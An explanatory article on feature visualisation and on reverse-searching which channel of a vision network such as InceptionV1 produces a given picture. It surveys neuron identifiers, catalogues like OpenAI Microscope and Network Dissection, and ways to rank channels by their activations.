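# Finding the neuron behind a picture: searching vision networks by visual appearance

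## From a neuron to a picture, and the reverse problem

Feature visualisation takes one small part of a neural network that recognises images and produces a picture that excites that part as strongly as possible. Researchers use these pictures to work out what a network has learned to detect, and some artists use the technique to make images. In reverse search, a person starts with a picture, or only an idea of how a picture should look, and wants to know which part of which network would produce it.

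The approach comes from neuroscience. In the 1950s Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex, and found a cell that responded strongly to edges at certain orientations. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) surveys the counterpart for artificial networks, which Erhan, Bengio and others first posed as a mathematical problem and called activation maximisation. Hubel and Wiesel had to guess which images to try, but for an artificial network a computer can calculate how to change an image so that a given cell responds more.

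### Layers, channels and neurons

A colour image enters a network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. The layer moves each filter across the image and, at every position, multiplies the numbers under the filter by its weights and adds up the results. A nonlinearity usually follows, most often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The outputs of one filter, laid out by position, form a new grid called a channel. Each number in that grid is the output of one neuron. All the neurons in a channel share a filter, so they respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. The next layer takes these channels as its input.

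Most of the examples below come from GoogLeNet, also called InceptionV1, a network for sorting photographs from the ImageNet dataset into categories. PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet* gives the sizes for one widely available version. The network has a few ordinary convolutional layers followed by nine larger blocks, each of which runs four branches side by side and joins their outputs into one list of channels. The block called 4c outputs 512 channels on a grid of 14 by 14 positions, or 100,352 neurons, but people usually use "a neuron" to mean one of the 512 channels.

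### Making the picture

Training a network changes its weights and leaves the images alone. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. It starts from random noise $I_0$, computes how strongly the chosen part responds, and then computes the gradient, which tells for every pixel whether a small increase would raise or lower that response. It moves the image a small step $\epsilon$ along the gradient and repeats, often thousands of times:

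$$I_{t+1} = I_t + \epsilon \, \frac{\partial J(I_t)}{\partial I_t}$$

The quantity $J$ is the objective. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, list several choices for it. Write $h_n[x,y,z]$ for the activation in layer $n$ at position $(x,y)$ in channel $z$, and let the layer have $X \times Y$ positions. The neuron, channel and layer objectives are then:

$$J_{\text{neuron}} = h_n[x,y,z]$$

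$$J_{\text{channel}} = \frac{1}{XY}\sum_{x,y} h_n[x,y,z]$$

$$J_{\text{layer}} = \sum_{x,y,z} h_n[x,y,z]^2$$

Some programs take the sum over a channel and others take the mean. For an image of fixed size, the two differ only by a constant factor, so the same image maximizes both unless the objective also includes a penalty term.

Images optimized for a neuron look different from images optimized for a channel. A neuron responds only to a limited patch of the image, its receptive field, so pixels outside that patch don't affect the neuron objective. The channel objective rewards the pattern everywhere in the image. In early layers, where receptive fields are small, this tiles the same motif across the whole picture, as the *Feature Visualization — Appendix* notes for GoogLeNet's layer 3a. Olah and colleagues used the channel objective for most of their images.

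A simpler way to learn what a channel responds to is to run many photographs through the network and keep those that activate the channel most, called its dataset examples. However, these don't show which part of a photograph caused the response. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if a channel responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch, the cause could be the bird or the branch. An optimised picture contains much less incidental detail, which is the main argument for making one.

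There is some trouble. An image that simply follows the gradient fills up with fine-grained noise, which excites the neuron strongly and tells a human viewer nothing. Olah and colleagues suspect that the steps at which a network shrinks its grids are partly to blame, because they imprint checkerboard patterns on the gradient. The cure is regularisation, any constraint that keeps the image closer to a natural one. In its simplest form it subtracts a penalty $R(I)$ from the objective:

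$$I^* = \arg\max_I \, \big( J(I) - R(I) \big)$$

The penalty may be the total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages both noise and sharp edges. Another method shifts, rotates and rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes build up. The strongest constraint is a learned prior. Nguyen and colleagues describe a second network that turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a realistic image, and the optimisation adjusts this code rather than the pixels. Learned priors give the most photographic results, but they make it unclear how much of the picture comes from the network under study and how much from the image generator. The same uncertainty affects any later attempt to trace such a picture back to a neuron.

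### DeepDream and its artists

The layer objective is better known as DeepDream. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015), in *Inceptionism*, usually began with a photograph instead of noise, picked a layer, and amplified whatever that layer detected. Lower layers produced strokes and ornaments, while higher layers produced whole objects. If a cloud looked slightly like a bird, amplification made it look more like one, so the network detected the bird more strongly in the next round, and eventually a detailed bird appeared. This happens because the formula squares each activation. The gradient of $h^2$ is $2h$ times the gradient of $h$, so each neuron's effect on the image is weighted by its current activation, which favors features that are already slightly active.

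The training data also matters. Evans (2019) observes in *Sensory Optimization* that networks trained on ImageNet, which includes 120 breeds of dog, fill their DeepDream images with dogs, while networks trained on the Places dataset produce arches and windows. DeepDream images are awkward for reverse search because each is produced from a layer and a starting photograph, and no particular channel need be responsible for what a viewer likes in it.

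Evans is interested in these images as art. A network that learned to label photographs has been trained on very little art, yet optimising an image for its responses yields abstract forms, hybrids and something like caricature. Evans calls these images art for the network, and argues that human artists may do something comparable when they shape an object to act on the human visual system. Evans acknowledges that the images lack global coherence and emotional expression, and that the training photographs were framed and processed for human viewers, which weakens the claim that the network had no exposure to pictorial conventions. This last caveat seems minor, since the images' practical appeal to artists does not depend on it. Ambrosi used DeepDream in the series "Dreamscapes", and Tom White made abstract prints that networks classify as everyday objects.

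[Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The caveat matters little in practice: Ambrosi used DeepDream in the series 'Dreamscapes', and Tom White made abstract prints that networks classify as everyday objects."]

Evans also reproduces animal photographs in which optimising for one neuron has added stripes or insect legs. Doing this requires the neuron's number. ProGamerGov's *neural-dream* (2020), a free DeepDream program, lets users select channels by number, and its documentation shows a photograph altered with channels 25, 108 and 119 of one layer. A user who wants a certain texture still has to find out which channel produces it.

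### What identifies a neuron

Researchers need layer and channel numbers to check each other's claims. OpenAI's announcement of Microscope, its online collection of feature visualisations, gives the example of a researcher who proposes that channel 447 of layer 4c in InceptionV1 is a car detector, built from a wheel detector (4b:373) and a window detector (4b:237). The announcement also mentions common confusion about which of "five versions of InceptionV1" a speaker means.

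A complete neuron identifier therefore has to contain the model and its exact weights, the layer, the channel index and, if one neuron is meant, the position. "Layer 4c, channel 447" leaves out the model, and software libraries do not even agree on the layer. The code that TensorFlow (2016) provides for the same architecture starts each group of blocks at the letter b:

| Block in the fourth group | Name in PyTorch | Name in TensorFlow | Output channels, by branch |
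|---|---|---|---|
| First | inception4a | Mixed_4b | 192 + 208 + 48 + 64 = 512 |
| Second | inception4b | Mixed_4c | 160 + 224 + 64 + 64 = 512 |
| Third | inception4c | Mixed_4d | 128 + 256 + 64 + 64 = 512 |
| Fourth | inception4d | Mixed_4e | 112 + 288 + 64 + 64 = 528 |
| Fifth | inception4e | Mixed_4f | 256 + 320 + 128 + 128 = 832 |

Someone who looks up "4c" in the TensorFlow version gets the block before the intended one. Both blocks have 512 channels, so index 447 exists in each, and the program renders the wrong channel without an error message.

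Correcting the layer name does not help if the weights differ. Training starts from random values, and nothing ties a car detector to index 447. Swapping two filters in the same branch, along with the matching weights in the next layer, changes the numbering but not the network's behavior. Olah, Cammarata, Schubert and colleagues (2020), in *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1*, report that similar families of neurons recur across models, so a retrained copy may well contain a comparable detector, though its number will be different.

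PyTorch's version differs from the original InceptionV1 in design as well as weights. It adds batch normalisation, a rescaling step introduced after InceptionV1, and the third branch of each block uses 3 by 3 filters instead of 5 by 5, a difference labelled a "known bug" in a code comment. Counting from zero, index 447 of inception4c is the last channel of that third branch. Counting from one shifts every index by one, and a shift upwards here would cross into the fourth branch. Even within PyTorch, it can be unclear which model is meant, because *Lucent*, a feature visualisation library, supplies its own InceptionV1.

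Layer names can also refer to different stages inside a block. The channels in the *neural-dream* example belong to `inception_4d_3x3_reduce`, an intermediate layer that feeds the second branch. Its channel 108 is different from channel 108 of 4d's output, which comes from the first branch.

Finally, one can read a layer before or after its ReLU. Rendering code often marks the earlier reading with a suffix, as in `mixed4b_pre_relu`. Before the ReLU, a neuron can have a negative value, and the gradient shows how to raise it. After the ReLU, an inactive neuron has the value zero and passes on no gradient, so optimisation cannot progress from an image where the whole channel is inactive. The two readings also give different channel means for the same picture, which matters when comparing channels by their responses.

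### The reverse problem

Let $k$ stand for a complete identifier, $s$ for the rendering settings and $V(k,s)$ for the picture that feature visualisation produces from them. Given a picture $P$, reverse search looks through a set $K$ of candidates for the one whose picture comes closest:

$$k^* = \arg\min_{k \in K} \, d\big(P, V(k,s)\big)$$

Here $d$ is some measure of how different two pictures look. The set $K$ is manageable for a single network. The nine blocks of PyTorch's GoogLeNet have 5,488 output channels in total. Counting every position separately gives more than 1.2 million neurons, but the neurons in one channel share a filter, so people normally want to find the channel. If someone optimised the picture for several channels together, the answer is a target vector, a list of weights over the channels.

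Showing $P$ to the network and picking the channel that responds most is not guaranteed to find the target, because the usual objective raises one activation without limiting the others. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an image optimised for the class "hartebeest", which is likely to activate the "impala" unit too, since the two antelopes look alike. Other units may even be more active than the target.

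The difficulty of the search depends on what the searcher knows about $P$. In the easiest case, $P$ is an exact rendering from a known network with known settings. Olah and colleagues published their settings: 2,560 steps with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.05, random shifts of up to 16 pixels and then 8, rotations of up to 5 degrees, and changes of scale of up to 5 percent. In this case a correct identifier exists, and the searcher can test a candidate by rendering it under the same settings. Rendering is partly random, so even the right channel will probably not reproduce the picture pixel for pixel.

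A rendering of unknown origin is harder to trace to its neuron. It may be an uncaptioned file, or a screenshot from an article that identifies neurons by pictures instead of numbers. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues used pictures this way because hundreds of indices are hard to remember, and they compared each picture to a variable name in a program. Their readers could click a picture to reach the neuron, but a copied image loses the link. The rendering still has a correct identifier, though the neuron may be in a network the searcher does not have. Lucid, a visualisation library, offers 27 vision models, and $K$ grows with every model and every retrained copy.

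When the search starts from a desired look, $P$ may be a photograph, a painting or a phrase such as "overlapping blue feathers". No neuron produced it, so there is no correct identifier to recover. Some channels still fit better than others, and the measure of fit depends on the purpose. An artist wants a channel whose rendering has the right look, while a researcher looking for a feather detector wants one that responds to feathers in photographs, whatever its rendering looks like.

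## Catalogues of neurons and their pictures

The simplest way to search by appearance is to render every channel once, store each picture under its identifier and look through the results. In the notation of the reverse problem, such a catalogue contains $V(k,s)$ for every candidate $k$ under fixed settings $s$, and the person searching it judges the difference $d$ by eye. Most catalogues list neurons by layer and number, which makes it easy to look up a known neuron's picture, but someone who has only the picture may have to look at thousands of others first. A few catalogues sort neurons by colour, texture or subject, which lets a searcher skip most of the pictures.

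### What browsing costs

Akanksha Devkar's Inception V1 Microscope, a website from 2026, has pictures of 5,804 InceptionV1 neurons, in the loose sense of "neuron" that means a channel. Spending two seconds on each takes

$$5{,}804 \times 2\ \text{s} = 11{,}608\ \text{s} \approx 3\ \text{h}\ 13\ \text{min}$$

Someone looking for one exact rendering can stop on finding it, on average about halfway through if its place in the order is random, but someone with only a general look in mind has to view every picture, because a later one may match better. Two seconds is just enough time to reject a picture, so studying a shortlist of 60 for half a minute each would add 30 minutes.

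Spending an afternoon searching one network is tolerable, but the search takes much longer if the network is unknown. Lucid's 27 models would take about 87 hours if each were as large as InceptionV1. Few people can judge pictures consistently for that long, so a searcher needs a way to rule out large groups of neurons without looking at them. The easiest is to work out from the picture's appearance which layer it probably comes from.

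### Choosing the layer first

A hobbyist's GitHub page, *Deepdream Layers Image Examples*, has pictures for whole layers but none for single channels. It shows DeepDream images made with different layers of BVLC GoogLeNet, another version of the network, using the default settings of Google's DeepDream notebook. It lists 81 layer names in order of depth, from `conv1/7x7_s2` to `inception_5b/output`, including stages inside each block, such as `inception_4c/3x3`. Even if each name had one picture, a viewer could see them all in under three minutes.

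A match in this list doesn't identify a channel, because the DeepDream objective amplifies a whole layer at once, but it does narrow the search. In PyTorch's version, the 3 by 3 branch of block 4c has 256 of the 5,488 channels in the nine blocks. Stages whose names end in `/pool` have no filters of their own. They take local maxima of the previous block's output, so a texture found under `inception_5a/pool` comes from block 4e rather than 5a.

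The *Feature Visualization — Appendix* shows every channel of GoogLeNet from layer 3a to layer 5b, and clicking on a channel opens more about it. Visitors can browse only by layer, but each layer has a short remark on what its pictures tend to look like, and most have a few labelled examples. The table below lists each layer's remark, its number of channels in PyTorch's version of GoogLeNet, and the time needed to view those channels at two seconds each.

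| Layer | Channels | Viewing time | Typical pictures | Labelled examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 256 | 9 min | Small textures, tiled across the image | |
| 3b | 480 | 16 min | More complex textures, still very local | |
| 4a | 512 | 17 min | Complex patterns, some parts of objects | Bookshelves, dog eyes, birds |
| 4b | 512 | 17 min | Parts of objects, with more context | Architecture, fluffy rope, billiard balls |
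| 4c | 512 | 17 min | Objects and small scenes | Palm trees, wheels, dogs on leashes |
| 4d | 528 | 18 min | Particular kinds of animal part | Dog snouts, snake heads, restaurant dishes |
| 4e | 832 | 28 min | Particular species, elaborate textures | Turtle shells, cat fur, sombreros |
| 5a | 832 | 28 min | Specific subjects, hard to make out | Candles, brass instruments, traffic lights |
| 5b | 1,024 | 34 min | Collages with little clear meaning | |

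A searcher with a particular look in mind should choose a layer by that look. Someone who wants a fine repeating texture can start with 3a and 3b and look through both in 25 minutes. For a recognisable wheel, 4c is a good place to begin, and 3a and 3b are a waste of time. The appendix recommends 4c to newcomers as probably the most rewarding layer to explore first, but that advice is for people with no particular look in mind.

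However, the kinds of features detected in different layers overlap. Texture detectors still occur in 4e, where they respond to elaborate surfaces such as ice cream, bread and cauliflower, so a search for a rich texture shouldn't stop at 3b. The objective also affects the picture. From 4c onwards, the appendix suggests looking at pictures made with the neuron objective as well, because those made with the channel objective become hard to read. A clean picture of one wheel and a crowded field of overlapping wheels may therefore come from the same channel, so a searcher should compare the motif and ignore the composition.

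When a look could belong to more than one layer, it isn't always best to begin with the likeliest. Suppose the searcher gives layer A a probability $p_A$ of containing the match and layer B a probability $p_B$, and the layers have $n_A$ and $n_B$ pictures. Starting with A delays any find in B by $n_A$ pictures, which costs $p_B n_A$ pictures on average. Starting with B costs $p_A n_B$. So A should come first when

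$$\frac{p_A}{n_A} > \frac{p_B}{n_B}$$

Someone who gives 4e a 40 percent chance and 4c a 30 percent chance should still begin with 4c, because 0.30/512 is greater than 0.40/832. The rule assumes that the searcher will recognise the match on seeing it. It also tends to put small layers first, which helps because the pictures in 5b, the largest layer in the table, have little clear meaning.

### OpenAI Microscope

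The appendix covers one network. In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, which covered several. The announcement gives the number as eight in its opening sentence and nine further down. Synced's *OpenAI Puts CV Models Under Their Microscope* (2020) repeats the eight, while The Next Web (2020) quotes the passage with nine. The models included InceptionV1, a ResNet and a version of AlexNet trained on photographs of places.

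According to the news site InfoQ, a Microscope user chose a "location", meaning a layer in a diagram of the network, and then a "technique", meaning the kind of picture to show there. Microscope offered feature visualisations, the dataset images that activated a unit most, and plots of how the unit responded to families of synthetic images. Every neuron also had its own link. This is the most useful feature for reverse search after the pictures, because a person who found the right picture also had the neuron's model, layer and number.

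Microscope mainly saved its users computation. Lucid generated all the pictures in Microscope, and anyone could run Lucid at home, but OpenAI estimates that rendering a network systematically can take hundreds of GPU hours. According to the announcement, the wait to see a single neuron is minutes without Microscope and seconds with it. At one minute per neuron, a full set for InceptionV1 would take 97 hours. OpenAI also credits the faster browsing with the discovery of high-low frequency detectors, neurons that respond where a finely patterned area meets a smoother one. Browsing has an advantage in cases like this, because nobody had been looking for such neurons and so nobody had a description to search for.

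Microscope had the same weakness as the appendix for finding a neuron by a known look, but on a larger scale. InfoQ reports hundreds of thousands of neurons for each model. The passage that The Next Web quotes from OpenAI gives that figure for all the models together, which fits better with the 5,804 neurons in InceptionV1. Looking through even 200,000 pictures at two seconds each would take 111 hours. Neither the announcement nor InfoQ's account mentions a way to search by appearance.

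Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) report in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that they moved CLIP, OpenAI's model for matching images with text, into Microscope, and that Goh developed a "zero-shot neuron search" which made neurons easy to discover. The people who built the catalogue evidently wanted a search tool, so browsing was probably too slow for them as well.

OpenAI's announcement still linked to Microscope in August 2026, but the link alone does not establish that the site still runs. Anyone who depends on a picture there would be wise to save it with its identifier.

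### Collections on Hugging Face

Two newer collections are on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. Devkar published the data for the Inception V1 Microscope around the end of July 2026 and updated it in August. Each neuron has one optimised picture and the ten ImageNet photographs that activated it most, in order. Each photograph comes with a crop of the region most responsible for the activation. The dataset has about 63,800 rows, which fits eleven entries for each of the 5,804 neurons. The catalogue labels every neuron by layer and channel number, starting with channel 0 of the first layer, `conv2d0`.

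The crops narrow down which part of a photograph the neuron responds to, which whole dataset examples don't. They also help when the reference picture is a photograph, because it is easier to compare with a photographic crop than with an optimised image. The total of 5,804 is four lower than the number of output channels in PyTorch's first three convolutional layers and nine blocks, another sign that an index from one version needs checking before use in the other.

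The other collection, the *CLIP Microscope ImageNet Dataset*, covers 2,560 neurons from the RN50x4 version of CLIP, with up to 100 top ImageNet images and one Lucid picture for each. According to OpenAI's *multimodal neurons*, the image half of this version is a scaled-up ResNet-50, and most of its neurons were easy to interpret using feature visualisation and dataset examples. Viewing all 2,560 Lucid pictures at two seconds each takes 1 hour 25 minutes.

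The files are in order of neuron number, which is also in each file name, as in `neuron_0123_lucid.png`. This makes the collection more practical than a website that shows one neuron at a time, because a searcher can download the Lucid pictures and lay out the whole layer on 26 contact sheets of up to 100 pictures each. If the wanted look has a strong colour or an obvious texture, the searcher can rule out most of a sheet at a glance. The file name of a matching picture gives the channel index.

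The dataset's description identifies the layer only as "Image encoder blocks". *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, a master's thesis (Bocini, 2025), describes a browser with matching contents and names the layer as `image_block_4/5/ReLU_2`, the last convolutional block before the network pools its features into one embedding. The layer has 2,560 channels on a 9 by 9 grid. Bocini's browser adds a heatmap of each neuron's activation over that grid and some statistics, including the ImageNet classes that activate the neuron most. Because the layer is close to the output, the collection is a poor place to look for simple strokes and textures, which are more likely to come from earlier layers that it leaves out.

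Bocini also made DeepDream pictures for some of these neurons. Lucid's regularisation produces pictures that people find easier to interpret, often at a lower activation, while Bocini's DeepDream procedure pushes the activation much higher and can make the subject unrecognisable. For neuron 89, which responds to photographs of Donald Trump, human raters recognised the subject in about 65 percent of distorted photographs and in none of the DeepDream pictures, although the DeepDream pictures excited the neuron most. Someone who found one of these pictures without a caption might look at the Lucid picture of neuron 89 and see no connection. Every catalogue uses one set of rendering settings, so someone trying to match a picture made with very different settings can miss the right neuron even when it is there.

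Two other sites are similar to these collections. Youngjin Shin's undated *Feature Visualization* playground has more than 1,500 InceptionV1 units and lets visitors switch between objectives, including channel, single neuron and layer. Serre Lab's *LENS Project* does have a search box, and each entry has a picture and photographic crops that show what activates it. But its entries are concepts that explanation methods extract for each ImageNet class, and a concept need not correspond to one neuron. A matching picture there is a useful description, but the reader still has to find the neuron's identifier.

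### Sorting by colour and class

A searcher who wants to avoid looking at every picture needs neurons sorted by something visible. *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity* (Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues, 2017) did this for VGG-M, whose five convolutional layers have 96, 256, 512, 512 and 512 channels. With one picture per channel, there are 1,888 pictures, which would take 63 minutes to browse at two seconds each.

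Their pictures, called neuron features, come from averaging photographs and involve no optimisation. For each neuron, they take the image crops that excite it most, up to 100 of them, and keep only those that reach at least 70 percent of its highest activation. If $I_j$ is a crop, $a_j$ the activation it causes and $a_{\max}$ the highest activation found, the neuron feature is

$$\mathrm{NF} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{a_j}{a_{\max}}\, I_j$$

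When the crops resemble each other, their average has a clear shape, such as a dog's face or a flower. A blurred average means that the crops vary and no single look describes the neuron. A neuron feature won't closely resemble an optimised rendering, so this catalogue suits someone starting from a photograph or an imagined look better than someone tracing a DeepDream image.

The first of their two indices measures colour. They plot the colours of a neuron feature in a space where one axis, $\mathbf{b}$, runs from dark to light and the others carry hue. They then find the direction $\mathbf{v}$ along which the colours vary most, giving more weight to pixels on which the crops agree. The index is the angle between the two directions, divided by 90 degrees:

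$$\alpha = \frac{1}{90^\circ}\arccos\left(\frac{\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{b}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}\right)$$

A neuron feature that varies only between dark and light scores 0, and one that varies only in hue scores 1. If the crops have many different colours, their average turns greyish and the score stays low. The angle alone does not distinguish red from green, but Rafegas and colleagues point out that a standard colour-naming method can name the colour.

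About 40 percent of the neurons in the first layer were selective for colour, 30 percent in the second and around 20 percent in the deeper ones. One neuron in the fourth layer responds to red mushrooms. Someone looking for strong colour in a 512-channel layer could therefore sort by this index and inspect only the top 100 or so neurons, which would cut the inspection time from 17 minutes to under four. However, the index describes the average colour of photographs, and an optimised picture of the same neuron may have other colours, so it is safer to rank neurons by the index than to exclude them.

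Their second index measures how many ImageNet classes excite a neuron. Let $N$ be the number of top images and $M$ the smallest number of classes that accounts for a chosen share of the neuron's activation. Then

$$\gamma = \frac{N-M}{N-1}$$

In their experiments they set the share to 100 percent, so $M$ is the number of classes among the top images. A neuron whose 100 top images all come from one class scores 1. If they come from 20 classes it scores 0.81, and if they come from 40 it scores 0.61. More than half of the neurons in the fifth layer scored above 0.6, but only about 5 percent in the third layer were "quite class selective" and none in the first layers were. Exceptions included a digital-clock neuron in the second layer.

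This index can mislead someone searching by appearance, because a neuron whose top 100 images all show dogs would score only 0.40 if the dogs came from 60 of ImageNet's breeds. Rafegas and colleagues partly deal with this by showing a cloud of class names, including the broader categories above each class, beside the neuron feature. For someone looking for dog faces, those broader names are more useful than the score.

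### Sorting by named concepts

A class label names the main object in a photograph, so it is little help in finding a neuron that responds to stripes. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) labelled units with a wider vocabulary. They combined several collections of annotated images into a dataset called Broden, which covers 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Annotators had marked exactly which pixels belong to most of these concepts, but textures and scenes are labelled for the whole image.

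The procedure treats each unit as if its job were to mark out a concept in a picture. It runs every Broden image through the network and finds, for unit $k$, the activation level $T_k$ that the unit exceeds at only 0.5 percent of all positions. It enlarges the unit's activation map to the size of the concept's annotation and marks the area where the map reaches $T_k$. If $M_k$ is that area and $L_c$ is the area annotated with concept $c$, the score is their intersection over union, or IoU:

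$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images that have labels of the same category as $c$. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept when the score exceeds 0.04. If a unit qualifies for several concepts, they use the one with the highest score. They scored units in AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-152, trained on objects or scenes, and in several AlexNet variants trained without labels.

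The result is a list of neurons under headings that describe how things look. A results page from MIT CSAIL, the laboratory where Bau and colleagues worked, can be sorted by label, score or unit number. Someone looking for veins in one network's first layer can sort by label and find five units under "veined", of which unit 11 has the highest score, 0.11. Unit 66 has the highest score for red, also 0.11. Most of the layer can't be found this way, because only 13 of its 96 units reached a score of 0.04, and those 13 covered only seven concepts.

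The threshold is low. If a unit's marked area and a concept's area are equally large, they reach an IoU of 0.04 when only about 8 percent of each overlaps the other. Scores are this low partly because the cut-off is fixed. The marked area covers only about 0.5 percent of the dataset, so a colour that fills more than an eighth of all pixels cannot reach 0.04 even if the unit never fires on anything else. A low score for a common colour is therefore weak evidence that the unit doesn't detect that colour. Bau and colleagues report that changing the threshold alters how many detectors each network has but leaves the ranking of the networks stable. This supports their comparison of networks but is less helpful for judging whether a particular unit will look veined.

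*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) notes that even in ResNet, the network with the best results, only a small fraction of units exceed 4 percent for any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. The best examples that Bau and colleagues show reach about 30 percent. The paper also objects that a matching label does not prove the network uses the unit for that concept, but this matters less here because an artist who wants veins can use a vein-like unit whatever its role in classification.

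A check with human raters is more relevant to visual appearance. For each unit of an AlexNet trained on places, raters saw 15 images with the most activating patches highlighted and judged whether a phrase described most of the patches. In the last convolutional layer, they accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels and 91 percent of the labels written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37 and 82 percent. Bau and colleagues explain that Broden's colours and textures matched good interpretations for only a minority of units in that layer. The labels are therefore least reliable in the layers where a person looking for simple patterns and textures would start.

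Even a reasonable label may not be the one a searcher would try. For one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer, the procedure chose "crosswalk" where a human had written "horizontal lines". Both describe the same white stripes, but someone looking for horizontal lines wouldn't think to search for "crosswalk". Later tools, such as *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), write their own descriptions of a unit. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* presents another, which works from the image regions that excite the unit most.

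### Families sorted by hand

People can sort neurons by shapes that aren't annotated in any dataset. Researchers in the Circuits project, who study neurons and their connections to work out how networks compute, sorted the neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1 by hand. These layers, `conv2d0` to `mixed3b`, have 1,056 neurons, which would take 35 minutes to browse. The researchers judged each neuron by its feature visualisation, its dataset examples, and the weights that link it to the layers before and after.

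The families are named for visual features, which become more complex in deeper layers. The first layer consists mostly of Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at one angle, and colour-contrast detectors. By `conv2d2` there are detectors for tiny curves and corners, and about a quarter of the units might count as line detectors. Layer `mixed3a` has detectors for small circles and triangles, and neurons that respond to the absence of colour. Detectors for spirals, fur that parts in a particular direction, and boundaries between objects appear in `mixed3b`. These names give a searcher a more specific guide to the shallow layers than "textures" does, and the Distill appendix is least useful for those layers.

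Grouping neurons into families also helps because it isn't unusual for a dozen of them to detect the same feature at different angles or in different colours. A person who wants a curve bending to the left can pick the curve family and then compare its members, without searching the rest of the layer. The groupings are available as one JSON file per layer, so a short program can fetch the pictures of one family.

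The researchers call the families ad hoc. They suspect that some reflect real divisions in the network, but they regard others as convenient groupings or have low confidence in them. Some neurons became the subject of whole articles, while others got only a few minutes of attention. Layer `mixed3b` has many units that fit no family well, because they are too complex to describe by a simple shape and not yet specific to any object. A searcher who finds nothing in the obvious family should therefore check these units before giving up on the layer.

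Their comparison with Network Dissection favours sorting by hand for this kind of search. In `mixed3b`, they found many units that looked like curve or boundary detectors, judging by their dataset examples, but that Network Dissection matched weakly to something else, often an object that such an early layer could hardly detect. Unit 372 matched cats most strongly, but to the researchers it appeared to detect whiskers pointing left. Someone looking for a neuron that responds to fine parallel lines would have no reason to search for "cat" and so would miss it.

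Programmers sometimes leave smaller lists of this kind in their code. One set of example code for Lucid has comments with nicknames for a dozen InceptionV1 channels, including "pointilist" for channel 139 of `mixed3a`, "brush trokes" for 81 of `mixed3b`, "lattices" for 360 of `mixed4b` and "small fluffy" for 440 of `mixed4c` (original spellings). The names are one person's impressions and cover a tiny part of the network, but they are closer to what an artist would ask for than most of the labels in Broden. Rendering all twelve channels takes a few minutes.

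## Feeding the picture to the network and ranking the channels

Someone browsing a catalogue has to compare the picture with every entry by eye. A computer can automate much of this search by running the picture through the network once, which gives an activation map for every channel in a layer. Reducing each map to one number gives the response vector, and sorting that vector gives a ranked list of channels. This takes a few lines of code and runs in a few seconds. However, the top channel often isn't the one whose visualisation the searcher started with, so it helps to know what makes the wrong channels rank highly.

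### Preparing the picture

The picture's pixel values must be in the same format as those of the training images. For the version of GoogLeNet behind the original DeepDream pictures, the notebook *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)* reverses the colour order from red, green, blue to blue, green, red. It then subtracts an average value from each colour: 104 from blue, 116 from green and 122 from red. Other versions use different conventions, and using the wrong one produces no error message. If the colours are in the wrong order, a red mushroom is blue in the network's input, and a channel that detects red mushrooms may rank much lower.

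The size of the picture also matters. The training images were 224 pixels wide and high, and according to the notebook, high-resolution pictures may need shrinking before the network can pick up their features. But shrinking a picture from 1,024 to 224 pixels turns stripes nine pixels wide into stripes two pixels wide, which may excite a different channel. A searcher who doesn't know the original scale can run the picture at several sizes and compare the lists. Kalantidis, Mellina and Osindero (2015), in *Cross-dimensional Weighting for Aggregated Deep Convolutional Features*, point out that convolutional layers accept pictures of any size, so there is no need to squash a rectangle into a square. It also helps to crop away captions and borders first, because a white frame around a screenshot is a strong edge.

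### From a map to one number

The three simplest ways to reduce the map of channel $k$ to a single response $r_k$ are to take its mean, its maximum or its value at one chosen position. The channel objective maximises the mean, and the neuron objective maximises the value at one position.

Suppose a photograph shows a toy car on a lawn, and block 4c has a wheel channel and a grass channel. On its grid of 14 by 14, the wheel channel responds with 30 at two positions and 0 elsewhere, while the grass channel responds with 3 at every position. These invented numbers give the following results:

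| Reduction | Wheel channel | Grass channel |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.31 | 3 |
| Maximum | 30 | 3 |
| One position | 30 on a wheel, otherwise 0 | 3 |
| Square root of the summed squares (L2 norm) | 42.4 | 42 |
| Local maxima, then mean | 3.75 | 3 |

The mean favours patterns that fill the picture, while the maximum favours a pattern that appears strongly even once. *Summit* (2019), which presents a tool for exploring what InceptionV1 detects in each ImageNet class, uses the maximum because averaging can hide a channel that matters in only a small area. It describes the maximum as measuring how strongly a feature such as a dog's ear is present, and the sum as measuring how many places contain it. With the maximum, however, a single accidental spot, such as a compression artefact, can lift a channel to the top. The L2 norm falls between the two and gives almost equal results here.

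The last row of the table is the method from *Inverting the Feature Visualization Process for Feedforward Neural Networks* (Reinbold and Westermann, 2020). It takes the largest value in each 3 by 3 neighbourhood of the map, then averages these maxima. The 3.75 assumes no padding, and wheels far enough from each other and from the border. Reinbold and Westermann added the maximum step because a plain mean taken before the ReLU can lose the pattern completely. An edge filter gives a positive value on one side of a white bar and an equal negative value on the other, so the two cancel and only the border of the picture still contributes. They consider a plain mean probably good enough after a ReLU, which removes the negative values.

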